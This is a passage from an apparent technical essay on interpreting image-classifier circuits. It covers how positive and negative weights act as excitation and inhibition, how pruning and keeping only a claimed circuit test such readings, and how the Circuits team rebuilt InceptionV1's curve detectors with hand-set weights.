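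This argument also explains why the difference disappears without rectification. After a ReLU, a negative weight cannot raise the score. Functions such as tanh can output negative values, and a negative weight on a negative input raises the score. The search can then use both kinds of weight to excite the unit, and removing either kind does similar damage. The result is good evidence that rectification gives positive and negative weights different roles, but we can't tell from the images alone how much the negative weights matter.

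Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce got better evidence on that question by fitting models that predict the activity of neurons in monkey visual cortex from an artificial network's activations. In these models, too, removing positive inputs changed the preferred images more than removing negative ones. But according to Papernotes, models with only positive weights predicted the neurons' responses less accurately. The negative weights therefore carried information about responses to ordinary images, even though they had little influence on the images that excited the neurons most.

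An experiment on the monkeys' neurons supports the same conclusion. Clearing the background around a neuron's preferred feature increased the neuron's response. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce think less inhibition probably caused this, which fits their view that inhibition carries context. The experiment changed the image, not the connections, so other mechanisms could also be responsible.

The study also has something to say about whether the sign belongs to a neuron or to a single weight. It scores each channel by how consistent the signs of its outgoing weights are:

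$$D = \max(p_+,\, p_-),$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of positive and negative weights. An even split gives 0.5, and a channel whose outgoing weights all have the same sign gets 1, as biological neurons roughly do. Papernotes reports that the score starts near 0.5 in untrained networks and rises during training. Networks with higher average scores in the output layer also tended to be more accurate. Some channels therefore come closer to being excitatory or inhibitory neurons than the even mixture of weights would suggest, though this is a tendency and the sign of each connection still needs checking.

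Tests of a particular connection's sign are easier to interpret with fixed images than with images re-optimized after each removal of weights. The images should include near misses on which excitation and inhibition are both strong. If the target still doesn't respond to these after its negative weights are removed, the claim that inhibition was suppressing its response is wrong.

### Keeping only the claimed circuit

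Removing a connection shows whether the network was using it, but not whether the diagram is complete. To test completeness, one can remove everything outside the diagram. If a few excitatory and inhibitory inputs explain a neuron, it should respond in much the same way with only those inputs left.

Hamblin and colleagues ran this test in their study of pruning, where they also separated a circle detector's circuit into excitatory and inhibitory parts. One neuron in AlexNet, an older image classifier, depends on 12,864 earlier weight maps, but a circuit with just 13 of them still gave responses highly correlated with the original ones. Other neurons' responses deteriorated quickly as the pruning went further.

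Their measure is too weak a test of inhibition, though. They took the absolute value of the correlation between the original and pruned responses. A correlation doesn't change if all the responses rise by the same amount, and its absolute value doesn't change even if all of them reverse.

A high correlation can hide changes in whether the neuron fires, as it does for the three invented patches. The original pre-activations were 270, −50 and −70, and without the negative weights they are 280, 100 and 40. The correlation between the two sets is 0.98, but the original neuron fires on one patch and the altered neuron fires on all three. Applying the ReLU first would reduce the correlation only to 0.97. A better test of the signs would also check how often the two versions agree on whether the neuron fires.

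In their diagrams, Hamblin and colleagues colour each connection by the average sign of its weight map, which works when the map is nearly all positive or all negative. But a map into a high-low frequency detector has a positive half and a negative half, so its average could be close to zero even though both halves are essential.

Pruning can also favour one sign. For example, suppose a neuron has ten excitatory inputs that each contribute +50 and a hundred inhibitory inputs that each contribute −4, for a total of +100. Keeping the largest 10% of inputs by magnitude leaves ten excitatory inputs and one inhibitory input, which raises the total to +496. Keeping the largest 10% of each sign leaves one excitatory input and ten inhibitory inputs, which reduces the total to +10, a tenth of the original, and preserves the ratio of excitation to inhibition.

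Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, use this idea, which they call sign-aware pruning. They prune positive and negative connections in AlexNet separately, and choose how much to prune in each layer by measuring the effect on the loss. They extract one circuit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. These circuits use 6% of the original network and are 2% more accurate than the full network.

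The circuits share most of their early connections. On average, a circuit keeps about 93% of the weights in the first layer but 5.2% in the sixth. The median connection in the sixth layer belongs to 3 of the 1,000 circuits.

The improvement over earlier methods suggests that keeping excitation and inhibition in balance helps. But Andrade and colleagues both treated the signs separately and introduced a new rule for dividing the pruning among layers, and their conference abstract doesn't show how much each change contributed. A circuit that outperforms the full network is good enough to recognise its category, but it can't be reproducing everything the full network does, including its mistakes. To test a reading of InceptionV1, one would want the circuit to respond like the original even where the original is wrong.

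The choice of replacement value matters more here than when removing one connection, because this test replaces nearly all of them. Pruning sets every omitted connection to zero, which removes the steady background inhibition along with the signals being tested. A circuit may then fail because its neurons fire too easily, even if it contains all the connections that matter. Žukowska's method gives the omitted connections the values they have on the photograph without its object. This keeps the background inhibition roughly in place, so the test measures whether the circuit can supply the signals specific to the object. But the omitted connections can still help, since they carry information about the rest of the scene. Success with both kinds of replacement is therefore much stronger evidence for a circuit than success with either alone.

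### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

A pruned circuit keeps its trained weights, so a researcher can find one that works without understanding it. Setting the weights by hand removes that possibility. If the description of a circuit is wrong or leaves out something essential, a network built from the description should behave differently from the original.

The Circuits team rebuilt the curve detectors with hand-set weights. Olah calls this a clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for rebuilding a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, around 50,000 parameters in total. The team didn't have to choose each parameter separately because many neurons are rotated copies of each other, so describing one member of a family is enough to set the weights for the rest.

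The team based the design on their reading of InceptionV1's weights. Simple edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. Those two groups then feed the final curve detectors. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from simpler neurons that detect lines or curves running along the shape it is meant to detect.

*Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial and natural detectors match on synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations. Synthetic curves are easy to generate, as *Curve Detectors* points out, so the team could vary one property at a time. This kind of comparison can also reveal a mismatch, as it did for the software port with the wrong normalisation constants.

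The artificial neurons' responses are the best evidence that the team understood how curve detection works in InceptionV1, because five layers of hand-set weights would be unlikely to produce the right responses by luck. If the neurons had responded at the wrong orientations, or had needed connections that nobody had seen in the natural weights, that would have been evidence against the team's reading of the weights.

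The match is weaker evidence about the negative weights. Synthetic curves lack the textures, colours and competing shapes of photographs, and the artificial detectors handle colours and textures less well than the natural ones do. Some of InceptionV1's inhibition may be there to deal with these distractions. If so, its absence would barely affect a comparison on synthetic curves.

Reversed curves are the exception, because negative weights may stop the final detectors from responding to them. This is easy to test in the hand-set network by setting its negative weights to zero and remeasuring the responses to synthetic curves at every orientation. If a second, smaller peak appears half a turn away from the preferred orientation, the negative weights were suppressing it. If the responses stay the same apart from a constant shift, those weights aren't needed to reject reversed curves, at least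 in the hand-set network.

Repeating the edit in InceptionV1 would then test whether the natural circuit works the same way. Even if the two networks respond alike, the artificial detectors might not respond to reversed curves because of inhibition, while the natural ones rely on a strongly negative bias, or the other way round. If the same edit produces the same second peak in both networks, such a difference in mechanism becomes much less likely.

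Inserting the hand-set neurons into InceptionV1 tests something else, whether the later layers can use them. The natural comparison is with the accuracy of a network that has no curve detectors at all:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with hand-set detectors} - \text{accuracy with none}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy with none}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the hand-set detectors fully replace the natural ones, and a value of 0 means that they are no better than having none. The result depends on details that have little to do with curves, such as the scale of the activations, because the later weights are tuned to inputs of a certain size. Photographs also contain textures and colours that the synthetic tests leave out. A low value could therefore mean that the team had misunderstood curve detection, or that the natural neurons carry other information the network uses. To tell these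 apart, one would look at the photographs on which the hand-set and natural detectors disagree. If the hand-set ones mostly fire where the natural ones do not, they are most likely missing inhibition.
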